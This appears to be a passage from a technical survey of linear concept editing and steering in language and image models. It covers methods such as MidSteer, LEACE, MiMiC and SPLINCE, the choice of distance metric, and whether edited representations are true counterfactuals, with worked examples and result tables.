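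Satisfying the constraint on class statistics inside the network did not guarantee a change in the text it generated. A likely reason for the weak effect is that the constraint applies only to the vector that the map edits. A self-attention layer adds its output to a running representation that also carries the word "horse" forward from the prompt, and the edit does not change that part. Another possible reason is that the researchers estimated the concept covariances only at the last token of each prompt, while the model generates from many other positions. They tested neither explanation.

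Beyond the prescribed strength, the edit satisfies a different equation:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Z_1) = (1 - \beta)\,c_1 + \beta\,c_2.$$

At $\beta = 3$ this is $3c_2 - 2c_1$. If the concepts are equally common, the source mean moves three times the distance to the target mean. In the example above, the average horse ends at $(-4, 6)$, far from a typical motorcycle. The map still changes the representations as little as this new equation allows, but the equation no longer describes a swap. The theory doesn't give 3 as the right value, so we have to tune $\beta$ as we would the strength of any other steering vector.

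The overshoot also affects subjects that resemble the source. At $\beta = 3$, the cow in the worked example moves to $(-2, 3)$, higher than the motorcycle mean on the vertical axis. The same effect appears in SDXL, where cow prompts at that strength produce images with a cow score of 51.0, down from 72.7, and a motorcycle score of 66.7. On Llama 2, turning chihuahuas into muffins at $\beta = 5$ lowered the dog score on dog prompts from 9.7 to 3.7 and raised the muffin score to 3.1, while strengths of 2 or 3 caused little such damage.

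### Comparing edits at equal strength

Many of the published comparisons use the same $\beta$ for all methods, but $\beta$ is scaled differently in each. If the two concepts are equally common and the reflection passes through their midpoint, LEACE-Switch moves the source mean $\beta/2$ of the way to the target mean, while MidSteer moves it $\beta$ of the way, which is twice as far.

The cow images from SDXL suggest that this factor of two holds in practice. Here are the cow scores after editing horses into motorcycles, arranged so that the pushes should be equal:

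| Push, relative to the distance between the means | LEACE-Switch | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.2 ($\beta = 2$) | 72.2 ($\beta = 1$) |
| 1.5 | 71.4 ($\beta = 3$) | 71.6 ($\beta = 1.5$) |
| 2 | 64.6 ($\beta = 4$) | 65.9 ($\beta = 2$) |
| 2.5 | 54.4 ($\beta = 5$) | 55.1 ($\beta = 2.5$) |

When we match the effective strength of the two edits, MidSteer and LEACE-Switch damage cow images almost equally, so MidSteer's advantage here is that it protects the target concept, not that it spares other concepts. The strengths match less closely on Llama 2, where horse prompts get a motorcycle score of 8.6 with MidSteer at $\beta = 2$ and 7.1 with LEACE-Switch at $\beta = 4$. MidSteer may therefore also replace the source concept more effectively on that model.

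### Toxicity and violence

Gaintseva and colleagues also tried to swap toxicity for helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. They gave the model prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, then scored its answers for toxicity with the Detoxify classifier and for helpfulness with a reward model.

| $\beta$ | Simple reflection | LEACE-Switch | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.388 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.371 | 0.343 |
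| 3 | 0.369 | 0.344 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.393 | 0.339 | 0.330 |
| 5 | 0.380 | 0.346 | 0.281 |

The unedited model had a toxicity score of 0.371. MidSteer lowered this to 0.281 at $\beta = 5$, the best result in the comparison, but raised it slightly at $\beta = 1$, the only strength that satisfies the constraint. The helpfulness score was 0.117 without an edit and 0.117 or 0.118 at every strength of MidSteer, so by this measure the edit suppressed some toxicity without adding the target concept. Scores for unrelated concepts, such as politeness and mathematics, also hardly changed. The simple reflection at $\beta = 5$ raised toxicity slightly and reduced helpfulness to 0.029.

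MidSteer's lead over LEACE-Switch is hard to assess from these numbers. If we match the push as before, MidSteer at $\beta = 2$ scores 0.343 and LEACE-Switch at $\beta = 4$ scores 0.339, so MidSteer has no advantage there. The table has no LEACE-Switch results that match the stronger MidSteer edits. MidSteer's score also rises between $\beta = 3$ and $\beta = 4$ before falling again, which suggests that differences of about 0.02 may be noise.

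The result did not hold for Qwen2.5-14B. Its toxicity score was 0.265 without an edit, and MidSteer raised it to between 0.279 and 0.284 at the first three strengths. MidSteer's lowest score, 0.245 at $\beta = 4$, was about the same as LEACE-Switch's lowest, 0.244. The simple reflection lowered toxicity to 0.239, but at that strength helpfulness fell from 0.081 to 0.031.

For SDXL, the corresponding task was to turn violence into peace. The main results give the violence and peace scores for violent prompts together with the FID:

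| Edit | $\beta$ | Violence | Peace | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.6 | 71.8 | 0 |
| Simple reflection | 3 | 42.2 | 74.5 | 93.6 |
| Simple reflection | 5 | 20.8 | 96.5 | 122.2 |
| LEACE-Switch | 3 | 76.0 | 33.2 | 88.9 |
| LEACE-Switch | 5 | 28.2 | 54.5 | 121.6 |
| MidSteer | 3 | 12.5 | 90.5 | 101.5 |
| MidSteer | 5 | 6.0 | 94.0 | 134.6 |

MidSteer suppresses violence most, but at $\beta = 5$ it also changes the images most, with an FID of 134.6. The paper's text states that MidSteer has the highest peace score, but the simple reflection scores higher in this table. At $\beta = 3$, MidSteer removes more violence than either alternative does at $\beta = 5$ and distorts the images less, so it offers the best trade-off on these figures.

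The detailed CLIP scores in the appendix use a different scale and show somewhat different results. MidSteer at $\beta = 5$ does have the highest peace score on violent prompts there, 73.5 against 64.3 for the simple reflection. On prompts about peace, it raises the peace score from 54.9 to 65.0, while the other two methods lower it to about 48. But MidSteer interferes more with anger. At $\beta = 5$, images generated from angry prompts match "peace" better than "anger" (57.8 against 55.7), and their FID of 168.1 is the highest of the three methods. Anger probably lies close to violence in the representation, as cows do to horses.

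### The missing one-way baseline

Gaintseva and colleagues ran all of these tests themselves, with templates and scoring procedures they designed because concept switching had no standard benchmark. To check their choice of judge, they also scored answers with GPT-4o-mini, and MidSteer again ranked first on Llama 2 for all three pairs of everyday concepts at strengths 3 and 5. This supports the scoring of the answers, but it doesn't show that comparing methods at equal $\beta$ is fair.

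The baselines did not include MiMiC, which gives source inputs the mean and covariance of the target. Gaintseva and colleagues say it has a different objective, distribution matching, but it addresses the same practical task of turning horses into motorcycles without changing the motorcycles. Translating only the inputs recognised as horses would be an even simpler baseline. Both reflections in the comparison change target inputs by design, so the experiments show that a one-way edit preserves the target better than a two-way edit, but not whether MidSteer is the best one-way edit.

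MiMiC leaves motorcycles unchanged as long as a classifier recognises them, but it needs that classifier for every input. MidSteer needs no classifier during generation, but it protects motorcycles only if their whitened direction is nearly perpendicular to that of horses, and it also changes anything else whose representation resembles that of a horse. Which weakness does more harm probably depends on the concepts, because a classifier should easily distinguish horses from motorcycles but be less reliable at distinguishing toxic text from merely angry text.

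## What the smallest change means: the choice of metric

Each edit so far has minimised the mean squared Euclidean distance between original and edited representations. This distance counts a change of one unit equally in every coordinate, even if later layers respond strongly to one coordinate and ignore another. A more general measure weights the coordinates with a symmetric positive definite matrix $M$:

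$$\|u\|_M^2 = u^\top M u.$$

Every norm that comes from an inner product has this form. $M = I$ gives Euclidean distance, and $M = \mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$ doubles the weight of vertical movement in the squared distance. The choice of $M$ affects which map makes the smallest change for some of the edits, but not for all of them.

### Edits that do not depend on the norm

*LEACE* proves that a single map minimises $\mathbb{E}\,\|AX + b - X\|_M^2$ for every $M$ at once. In the running example, the constraint $A\delta = 0$ allows only maps of the form $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (a x_2, d x_2)$. If $m_{ij}$ are the entries of $M$, the mean squared change is

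$$2m_{11} + m_{11}(a-1)^2 + 2m_{12}(a-1)(d-1) + m_{22}(d-1)^2.$$

The last three terms are the squared $M$-norm of the vector $(a-1, d-1)$. They vanish at $a = d = 1$, the LEACE map, and are positive everywhere else. So the best edit is the same for every $M$, although its measured size depends on $M$.

The general proof uses the eigenvectors of $M$ as coordinate axes. The cost then becomes a weighted sum with one term per output coordinate,

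$$\sum_i m_i\, \mathbb{E}\,(a_i \cdot X - X_i)^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th row of $A$ and the data are centred. The constraint requires each row to satisfy $a_i \cdot \delta = 0$ and does not link the rows to one another. Each output coordinate is therefore a separate regression problem, and multiplying its error by a positive weight $m_i$ does not move the solution. (If a weight is zero, that row can be anything the constraint allows, and LEACE is one of several best maps.)

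The same reasoning covers LEACE-Switch and MidSteer, because their constraints also prescribe only what $A$ does to particular input vectors. Translation is just as robust. For a shift $S$ with a required average of $\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|S\|_M^2 = \|\delta\|_M^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|S - \delta\|_M^2,$$

and the second term is zero only if every point moves by $\delta$. EleutherAI proves the corresponding result for Oracle LEACE, which is the nearest label-dependent eraser under all these norms simultaneously.

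### Where the whitening comes from

*Mahalanobis distance* is Euclidean distance after whitening, with $M = \Sigma^{-1}$. Since the LEACE formula whitens the data, it may look like an edit designed for that distance. But the whitening comes from averaging over the data, as we can see by writing out the cost for centred data:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(A - I)X\|_M^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left(M\,(A-I)\,\Sigma\,(A-I)^\top\right).$$

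Here $M$ acts on the output side of $A - I$, while $\Sigma$ and the constraint act on the input side. Even if $M$ is the identity, an error along a direction in which the data vary widely adds more to the average error, so the best map avoids such errors.

The orthogonal projection instead minimises the change to the matrix itself, measured by the sum of the squared entries of $A - I$, which amounts to replacing $\Sigma$ with the identity. In the running example, this sum is 1 for the orthogonal projection and 2 for LEACE, while the mean squared change to the data is 3 for the orthogonal projection and 2 for LEACE. The earlier comparisons of LEACE with SAL, and of LEACE-Switch with the simple reflection, therefore tested whether an edit should account for the covariance of the data, not which norm it should use.

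LEACE also doesn't depend on the coordinates we use for the representations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a difference in means and a probe transform differently. If we replace every $x$ with $Bx$ for an invertible matrix $B$, the difference in means becomes $B\delta$, but the probe that gives the same scores has weights $B^{-\top}w$. LEACE uses $w$ only to compute scores and $\delta$ only to move points, so it performs the same edit in the new coordinates. Ablation, $h \mapsto h - (h \cdot s)s$, uses one vector for both purposes, so its effect depends on the coordinates.

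This matters wherever the network's computation does not fix the coordinates. Attention compares queries with keys by taking dot products, so, as Yao and colleagues explain, we can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and the key weights by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ without changing what the model computes. The lengths and angles of query vectors therefore depend on an arbitrary choice, and so does an orthogonal projection fitted to them. Models that encode word positions by rotating queries and keys allow fewer such changes, but usually enough for the problem to remain. These changes do not affect the residual stream, the running representation to which each layer adds its output, so they are not a reason to avoid measuring angles there.

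### Covariance matching under a weighted cost

The covariance-matching constraint, $A\Sigma_0A^\top = \Sigma_1$, is quadratic in $A$. It fixes the covariance of each pair of output coordinates, so we can no longer choose the rows of $A$ separately, and the weights in $M$ affect the result. Singh and colleagues derive MiMiC for Euclidean cost, though they mention in a footnote that any metric can define the transport cost.

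To find the best map for another $M$, we change to coordinates in which $M$ becomes Euclidean. Let $L = M^{1/2}$ and $y = Lx$. Then $\|x\|_M = \|y\|$, and the class covariances become $S_0 = L\Sigma_0L$ and $S_1 = L\Sigma_1L$. The MiMiC formula, applied to $S_0$ and $S_1$, gives the best matrix $B$ for $y$, and changing back gives the matrix for $x$:

$$A_M = L^{-1}BL.$$

Since $B$ is symmetric and positive definite, so is $MA_M = LBL$. Only one matrix $A$ satisfies the covariance constraint and makes $MA$ symmetric and positive definite, so checking these two conditions is a quick way to tell whether a given map makes the smallest change under $M$.

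Take the earlier example, in which class 0 is round, $\Sigma_0 = I$, and class 1 has the covariance $\Sigma_1$ with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The formula reduces to $A_M = M^{-1}(M\Sigma_1M)^{1/2}$. For $M = \mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$,

$$M\Sigma_1M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (M\Sigma_1M)^{1/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Halving the second row gives $A_M$, shown here beside the Euclidean solution:

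$$A_M = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_I = \frac{1}{\sqrt 5}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying each matrix by its transpose gives $\Sigma_1$, so both reach the target covariance. Each is cheaper under its own cost. The table shows the cost of reshaping class 0, to which the translation by $\delta = (2, 0)$ adds 4 in every case:

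| Matrix | Euclidean cost | Cost with doubled vertical weight |
|---|---|---|
| $A_I$ | 0.528 | 0.739 |
| $A_M$ | 0.573 | 0.675 |

A point offset from the class 0 mean by $(1, 1)$ ends up with an offset of $(1.79, 1.34)$ under $A_I$ and $(1.90, 1.26)$ under $A_M$. The weighted map moves it less vertically and more horizontally. With a general vertical weight $m$, the best matrix is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m^2 + 2m + 2}}\begin{pmatrix} m+2 & m \\ 1 & m+1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

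As $m$ grows, this map approaches the shear $(u_1, u_2) \mapsto (u_1 + u_2,\, u_2)$, which leaves the vertical coordinate unchanged. That shear looked wasteful under Euclidean cost, where its reshaping cost was 1.00.

We can also get $A_M$ by rotating class 0 clockwise by 8.1 degrees and then applying $A_I$. The rotation does not affect the statistics of a round class, but it changes where each point lands. Whether a rotation is unnecessary therefore depends on $M$. The more obvious method, which whitens the source class and then gives it the target's covariance ($A = \Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_0^{-1/2}$), makes the smallest change when $M = \Sigma_0^{-1/2}$, even though it seemed to include an unnecessary rotation. The choice of $M$ matters unless one class covariance is a multiple of the other, in which case the best matrix is a multiple of the identity for every $M$.

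If both classes are normally distributed, every $A_M$ maps the distribution of class 0 exactly onto that of class 1, so we cannot tell which metric we used by training a probe on the edited data. The metric determines which member of class 1 each member of class 0 becomes. To compare metrics, we therefore have to compare each edited input with its original, for instance by checking whether a detoxified comment is still about the same subject.

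### Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance needs no estimation, and it has some basis in how language models work. Most of them rescale the residual stream by its root-mean-square size before a layer uses it, so Euclidean length plays a part in the computation. But equally long changes in different directions may still have different effects on later layers.

Mahalanobis distance measures movement in standard deviations of the data and does not depend on the coordinates. For covariance matching, we also have to decide whose covariance to use. The inverse covariance of the source class, of the target class, or of any weighted average of the two all lead to the same matrix,

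$$A = \left(\Sigma_1\Sigma_0^{-1}\right)^{1/2}.$$

In the example this is $A_I$, because $\Sigma_0$ is the identity. The pooled covariance also includes the gap between the class means and gives a different answer. With equally common classes, it has rows $(2.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, and using its inverse as $M$ gives the same matrix $A_M$ we found for $\mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$.

The main weakness of Mahalanobis distance is that it equates rare movements with harmful ones. A small step along a direction in which the data hardly vary counts as large even if it doesn't affect the network's output, and a step along a high-variance direction counts as small even if it completely changes the output.

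### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose an inner product based on meaning. A language model stores an *unembedding vector* $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. The dot product of $\gamma(y)$ with the final representation $\lambda$ is the token's score, or logit, from which the model computes its probability. Two concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary freely, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The *causal inner product* makes the unembedding directions of such concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues estimate it as

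$$\langle\gamma, \gamma'\rangle_C = \gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma',$$

where the covariance is taken over the unembedding vectors. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) describes the matrix as a whitening matrix.

This formula applies to unembedding vectors, whereas steering edits the representation $\lambda$. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the change of coordinates that connects them. If we multiply centred unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix $A$ and representations by $A^{-\top}$, the output probabilities stay the same. With $A = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}$, the causal inner product becomes the ordinary dot product, and a change $\Delta$ in the representation has the squared length

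$$\Delta^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\Delta.$$

So for representations the weight matrix $M$ is the covariance, not its inverse. Moving $\lambda$ by $\Delta$ changes the logit of token $y$ by $\Delta \cdot \gamma(y)$, and the squared length of $\Delta$ is the variance of these changes over the vocabulary. A change that raises all logits equally has zero length. This is appropriate because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

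Researchers still build on this framework. For example, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies it to languages as concepts and to contrasts such as English and French. But the evidence that it captures meaning is disputed. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality Park and colleagues observed appears almost everywhere, including where their theory does not predict it. If that is right, near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence about whether two concepts are separable. Interpreting the metric as a variance of logit changes does not rely on that evidence, and is the better reason to use it for steering.

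The framework is also hard to apply to some of the concepts people most want to steer, because it learns a concept from pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) argues that truthfulness, for instance, doesn't correspond to specific token pairs. We could still estimate $\delta$ for truthfulness from whole texts and use $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ to measure the edit. But the formula is for the last layer, and an edit in an earlier layer affects the logits only through further nonlinear computation.

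### Measuring the change in the output

We can also measure directly how much an edit changes the model's predictions. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. Let $p_\lambda$ be the model's distribution over next tokens. For a small change $\Delta$ in the final representation,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda \,\|\, p_{\lambda + \Delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim p_\lambda}(\gamma(y))\,\Delta.$$

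This is half the squared length from the causal inner product, except that each token is now weighted by its probability. The two metrics agree, up to the factor of one half, when the model assigns every token the same probability.

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, with unembedding vectors $(\pm 1, \pm\sqrt 2)$. If all four are equally likely, the covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$, the weight matrix from the earlier example. If the probability is split equally between the two upper tokens, $(1, \sqrt 2)$ and $(-1, \sqrt 2)$, the covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$, and a small vertical movement has no effect on the output. If one token has almost all the probability, small movements in any direction hardly change the output.

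The output metric therefore varies from point to point, so the LEACE theorem does not cover it. *LEACE* suggests treating $M$ as a local approximation to any measure of divergence, such as KL, but its proof requires a single $M$ for the whole dataset. If the matrix is $M(x)$, we cannot take it out of the average over the data, and the row-by-row argument fails. Even a scalar $m(x)$ that weights some points more than others changes the best map.

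The earlier example with four data points, in which LEACE replaces $x_2$ with $x_1$, shows this. Suppose that movements of the two outer points, $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$, cost three times as much as movements of the other two, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. An eraser can still only replace $x_2$ with some multiple $kx_1$, and the weighted cost is lowest when

$$3(k - 2)^2 + k^2$$

is smallest, which happens at $k = 1.5$. The weighted cost is then 1.5, compared with 2 for LEACE. Both maps erase the label, but LEACE is no longer the smallest edit.

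One compromise is to average $M(x)$ over the data and use the result as a constant matrix. LEACE is then automatically optimal, and the formula for $A_M$ gives the corresponding covariance-matching map. But the quadratic approximation holds only for small changes, and shifting a class mean by the full $\delta$ may not be a small change.

It is also debatable whether an edit should change the output as little as possible. If we erase a concept to find out whether the model uses it, choosing the eraser with the smallest effect on the output biases the experiment towards finding no effect. The purpose of steering is to change the output, so a sensible metric would count only unwanted changes, and to define it we would have to say which changes are unwanted.

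No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared covariance matching under different norms on a language model, although the formula for $A_M$ makes this easy. The MiMiC results reported earlier all come from the Euclidean version, and it is unclear how much a different $M$ would improve them.

### SPLINCE: protecting a chosen task

For linear erasure, choosing a norm cannot help to protect a particular task, because LEACE is the best map for every constant $M$. We have to change the constraint instead. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, do this with a method called SPLINCE (also spelled SPLICE). Let $c_Z$ be the covariance of the representation with the concept to remove and $c_Y$ its covariance with the task label $Y$. SPLINCE makes the smallest change that satisfies

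$$A c_Z = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A c_Y = c_Y.$$

Both constraints act on the input side, so the norm again drops out. If both labels are binary, the solution is

$$x \mapsto x - \frac{q \cdot (x - \mu)}{q \cdot c_Z}\,c_Z, \qquad q = \Sigma^{-1}(c_Z - \kappa\,c_Y),$$

with the number $\kappa$ chosen so that $q \cdot c_Y = 0$. Like LEACE, SPLINCE moves points along the difference in means, but the score that determines how far they move ignores the task direction. The method fails if $c_Y$ is parallel to $c_Z$, because no map can remove a direction and keep it.

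In the running example, $c_Z$ is horizontal. The cost depends heavily on the direction of $c_Y$:

| Direction of $c_Y$ | SPLINCE map | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | $(x_2,\, x_2)$ | 2 |
| $(0, 1)$ | $(0,\, x_2)$ | 3 |
| $(5, 1)$ | $(5x_2,\, x_2)$ | 18 |

In the first row, SPLINCE coincides with LEACE because the task and concept directions are perpendicular after whitening. In the second, they are perpendicular only before whitening, and the two maps differ because LEACE would tilt $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$. In the third, the directions are nearly parallel, so SPLINCE has to stretch the data considerably to keep its covariance with the task.

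All three maps keep the same information, namely $x_2$. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if we retrain a linear classifier on the edited data without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), any two projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions, as long as the loss has a unique minimum. SPLINCE can therefore outperform LEACE only if the classifier is regularised or the part of the model after the edit is frozen.

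Their experiments support this. They removed gender from BERT representations of biographies while preserving the label "professor", and made the two increasingly correlated in the training data. When 90% of the examples were either male professors or women in other professions, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of $c_Y$, and SAL kept 0.1%. With a regularised classifier, SPLINCE was more accurate than both on test data without the correlation, but this advantage disappeared as they reduced the regularisation. SPLINCE also had no advantage on the full set of 28 professions, where gender is less closely tied to the task. Without retraining, accuracy there was 81.1% with either LEACE or SPLINCE.

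For frozen models, they used prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and measured the odds of "he" against "she" as the next word. Each profession had two scores, one for how male its stereotype is and one for how far the word itself indicates a man, as "waiter" does and "waitress" does not. The aim was to remove the influence of the stereotype and keep that of the factual gender. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" rise with one unit of each score, after an edit to the last layer:

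| Edit | Llama 2 7B: stereotype | Llama 2 7B: factual | Llama 2 13B: stereotype | Llama 2 13B: factual | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Llama 3 8B: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.84 | 20.20 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.84 | 4.81 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 16.32 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.81 | 33.24 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

A factor of 1 means no influence, so all three edits remove the stereotype and slightly overshoot. SPLINCE retains the strongest factual influence, but not at its original strength. The factor rises by more than half on both Llama 2 models and falls by about 30% on Llama 3. On Llama 2 7B, LEACE is closer to the original value than SPLINCE. Editing the last nine layers of that model raised the factor to 78 with SPLINCE and 26 with LEACE.

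The third row of the running example suggests why SPLINCE can exaggerate the task. When concept and task are correlated, part of $c_Y$ lies along the direction that the edit removes, so the edit has to amplify what remains to keep $c_Y$ unchanged. The same effect is visible in a test on photographs of faces. When SPLINCE removed smiling and preserved glasses, it darkened the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lightened it for people without.

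On WinoBias, which tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right profession regardless of stereotype, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other edits did on two of three Llama models. Its accuracy on Llama 2 7B fell as Holstege and colleagues edited more layers, possibly because the task label has 40 values and so fixes many directions. They acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort representations and sometimes fails in middle layers, and that they have no theory of when preserving $c_Y$ improves on LEACE.

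SPLINCE also faces the conflict between overall and subgroup erasure. He and colleagues show that if the task and the concept are correlated, keeping the linear task signal necessarily leaves the representation correlated with the concept among inputs that share a task label.

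## Whether an edited representation is a counterfactual

If we apply a swap to the representation of a man's biography, the result may not be the representation that the biography would have had if it described a woman. That would be a counterfactual for a single input, and the guarantees behind these edits concern only averages over a class. Readers may assume otherwise because MiMiC's full name includes the word "counterfactuals".

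### What a counterfactual asks

*scCBGM* (2026), a paper on editing measurements of single cells, gives a compact version of the standard definition. A counterfactual asks what an observed variable would have been if we had set one of its causes to a different value and kept everything else fixed, including the unobserved background. For a text, we can write the representation as

$$X = g(Z, Y, U),$$

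where $Z$ is the concept, $Y$ is another attribute, such as profession, and $U$ is everything else that shaped the text. For an input with $Z = 0$, the *representation counterfactual* is $g(1, Y, U)$, with the same $Y$ and $U$. We observe only $g(0, Y, U)$, unless someone writes the second text or we simulate the data ourselves. *scCBGM* uses simulation to get true pairs, by holding the random background fixed and generating the outcome twice.

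The argument that a swap produces this vector has two parts. The edit gives the source class the statistics of the target class, so each edited representation is what it would have been if the input had belonged to the target class. The edit is also as small as possible, so it changes only the concept.

We can grant that the statistics match, as MiMiC guarantees for means and covariances. The rest of the argument doesn't follow from this.

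### Many maps between the same two classes

Let $U$ be standard normal, and compare two ways in which a one-dimensional representation could arise:

$$X = (2Z - 1) + U \qquad \text{or} \qquad X = (2Z - 1)(1 + U).$$

In both models, class 0 is normal with mean $-1$ and variance 1, and class 1 is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, but the counterfactuals differ. For a class 0 input at $-0.5$, the first model gives a background of $U = 0.5$ and a counterfactual of 1.5, while the second gives $U = -0.5$ and a counterfactual of 0.5. The correct edit is $x \mapsto x + 2$ in the first model and $x \mapsto -x$ in the second. Both edits map the class 0 distribution exactly onto the class 1 distribution, so we cannot determine which is right from labelled data, however much we have.

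The least-change criterion selects $x + 2$, which has a mean squared change of 4 instead of 8. This is the correct counterfactual only if the first model is true, since the definition of a counterfactual doesn't require it to be close to the original. With more dimensions, there are more possible edits, and even the choice of norm changes which member of class 1 each member of class 0 becomes.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) connects this problem to erasure. It considers erasers that apply an invertible map $f_c$ to each class $c$ and give all classes the same distribution. We can then recover any input from its erased version and its label. Applying the inverse map of the other class instead gives a candidate counterfactual:

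$$x \mapsto f_1^{-1}(f_0(x)).$$

If an eraser removes only the concept, an input and its counterfactual have the same erased representation. Oracle LEACE does this when the classes differ only in their means, and undoing it with the other class's mean gives the counterfactual $x + \delta$. Ordinary LEACE usually removes more than the concept, because it also erases variation within each class.

Saillenfest points out that infinitely many erasers meet these requirements, each with its own counterfactuals. He narrows the choice by assuming that a representation and its counterfactual differ roughly by a translation. His algorithm repeatedly rotates the data and reshapes each coordinate into a standard normal distribution, separately for each class. The first reshaping moves each class's medians to zero, so the counterfactuals lie mostly along the line between the class centres. The translation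 assumption may be sensible for language models, but class statistics can't confirm it.

A common shift also requires the concept to act the same way in every context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), steering along a factuality direction had roughly the expected effect when the prompt was otherwise empty. But after a conversation about chakras, the same edit made the model answer as though the factual questions were non-factual. The effects were more consistent in a conversation about consciousness.

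### When another attribute moves too

The claim that only the concept has moved can fail even when the representation is as simple as possible. Suppose it has two coordinates that record $Z$ and $Y$ directly. $Z$ says whether a biography describes a woman, and $Y$ whether it describes a nurse. The classes are equally common, with

$$P(Y = 1 \mid Z = 1) = 0.8, \qquad P(Y = 1 \mid Z = 0) = 0.2.$$

The class means are $(0, 0.2)$ and $(1, 0.8)$, so $\delta = (1, 0.6)$. Moving the mean of the men onto the mean of the women also moves the profession coordinate by 0.6:

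| Input | Share of class 0 | After adding $\delta$ | Counterfactual with $Y$ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, not a nurse: $(0, 0)$ | 80% | $(1, 0.6)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Man, a nurse: $(0, 1)$ | 20% | $(1, 1.6)$ | $(1, 1)$ |

Neither edited point is the counterfactual, and neither is the representation of any real input. Matching covariances doesn't help because the two classes have the same covariance, so MiMiC reduces to the translation. LEACE-Switch moves these two points to the same places as the translation does.

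A map that matched the whole distribution of class 1 would be worse in one respect, because it would have to change the profession of at least 60% of the men, since 20% of the men are nurses and 80% of the women are. The true counterfactuals of the men have a mean of $(1, 0.2)$, which differs from the mean of class 1. So when the concept is correlated with an attribute that should stay fixed, an edit that matches the target class does not produce true counterfactuals.

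Whether the attribute should stay fixed depends on what question the counterfactual is meant to answer. If being a woman makes people more likely to become nurses, some of the men would have become nurses had they been women, and a counterfactual that includes this effect should change their profession. The class statistics don't show whether the correlation arises this way. Even if it does, each person either changes profession or doesn't, so adding 0.6 to everyone gives the wrong vector for every individual, although the average is right.

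In this example, a step along the weights of the best linear probe would give the right answer, because the probe depends only on the first coordinate. In the running example with correlated noise, the same step would give the wrong answer if the noise belongs to the background, because the counterfactual of a class 0 input is then $x + \delta$ and the probe's weights point in a different direction from $\delta$. So we can't fix the problem by always choosing one of the two directions.

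### Reading edited vectors as text

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, showed such side effects by turning edited vectors back into text. They encoded short biographies from the Bios dataset with the GTR-base model, edited the vectors, and decoded them with a second model trained to reconstruct a text from its vector. The decoder generates a draft, encodes it, compares the result with the given vector, and revises the draft up to 20 times.

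Five annotators then judged the gender of the person described. After MiMiC edits from female to male, they read 82% of the texts as describing a man, compared with 3% of the originals. After edits from male to female, they read 86% as describing a woman, compared with 10% of the originals. By this measure, MiMiC usually changes the intended concept.

When Avitan and colleagues applied LEACE to biographies of women, the share that annotators read as male rose from 11% to 66%, and only 8% were unclear. So the mean that the classes share after erasure need not correspond to a gender-neutral text, at least for this decoder.

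Changing the gender also changed other details. To separate the edit's effect from the decoder's, the researchers compared word counts in text decoded from edited and unedited vectors. Changing men to women made "ms" and "she's" more frequent, as intended, but it also increased "domestic" and "maternal" and made "prof", "enterprise" and "hardware" rarer. Doctors' title often changed from "Dr." to "Ms". Changing women to men made "developer" more frequent. In one example, a male lawyer who handled a "variety of different issues" became a woman whose practice included family law.

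The example with nurses would lead us to expect this, but the decoder may account for part of it. The researchers trained the decoder further on Bios, where gender and profession are correlated, so it could fill in a likely profession when the vector is ambiguous. The comparison with unedited vectors can't rule this out, because edited vectors may be more ambiguous. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two sources, and that the decoder also changes numbers and places.

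The decoded texts were useful all the same. Adding them to the training data of a profession classifier reduced the true-positive-rate gap between men and women:

| Training data | Gap (percentage points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 14.3 | 86.4% |
| Originals without gender markers | 11.2 | 85.3% |
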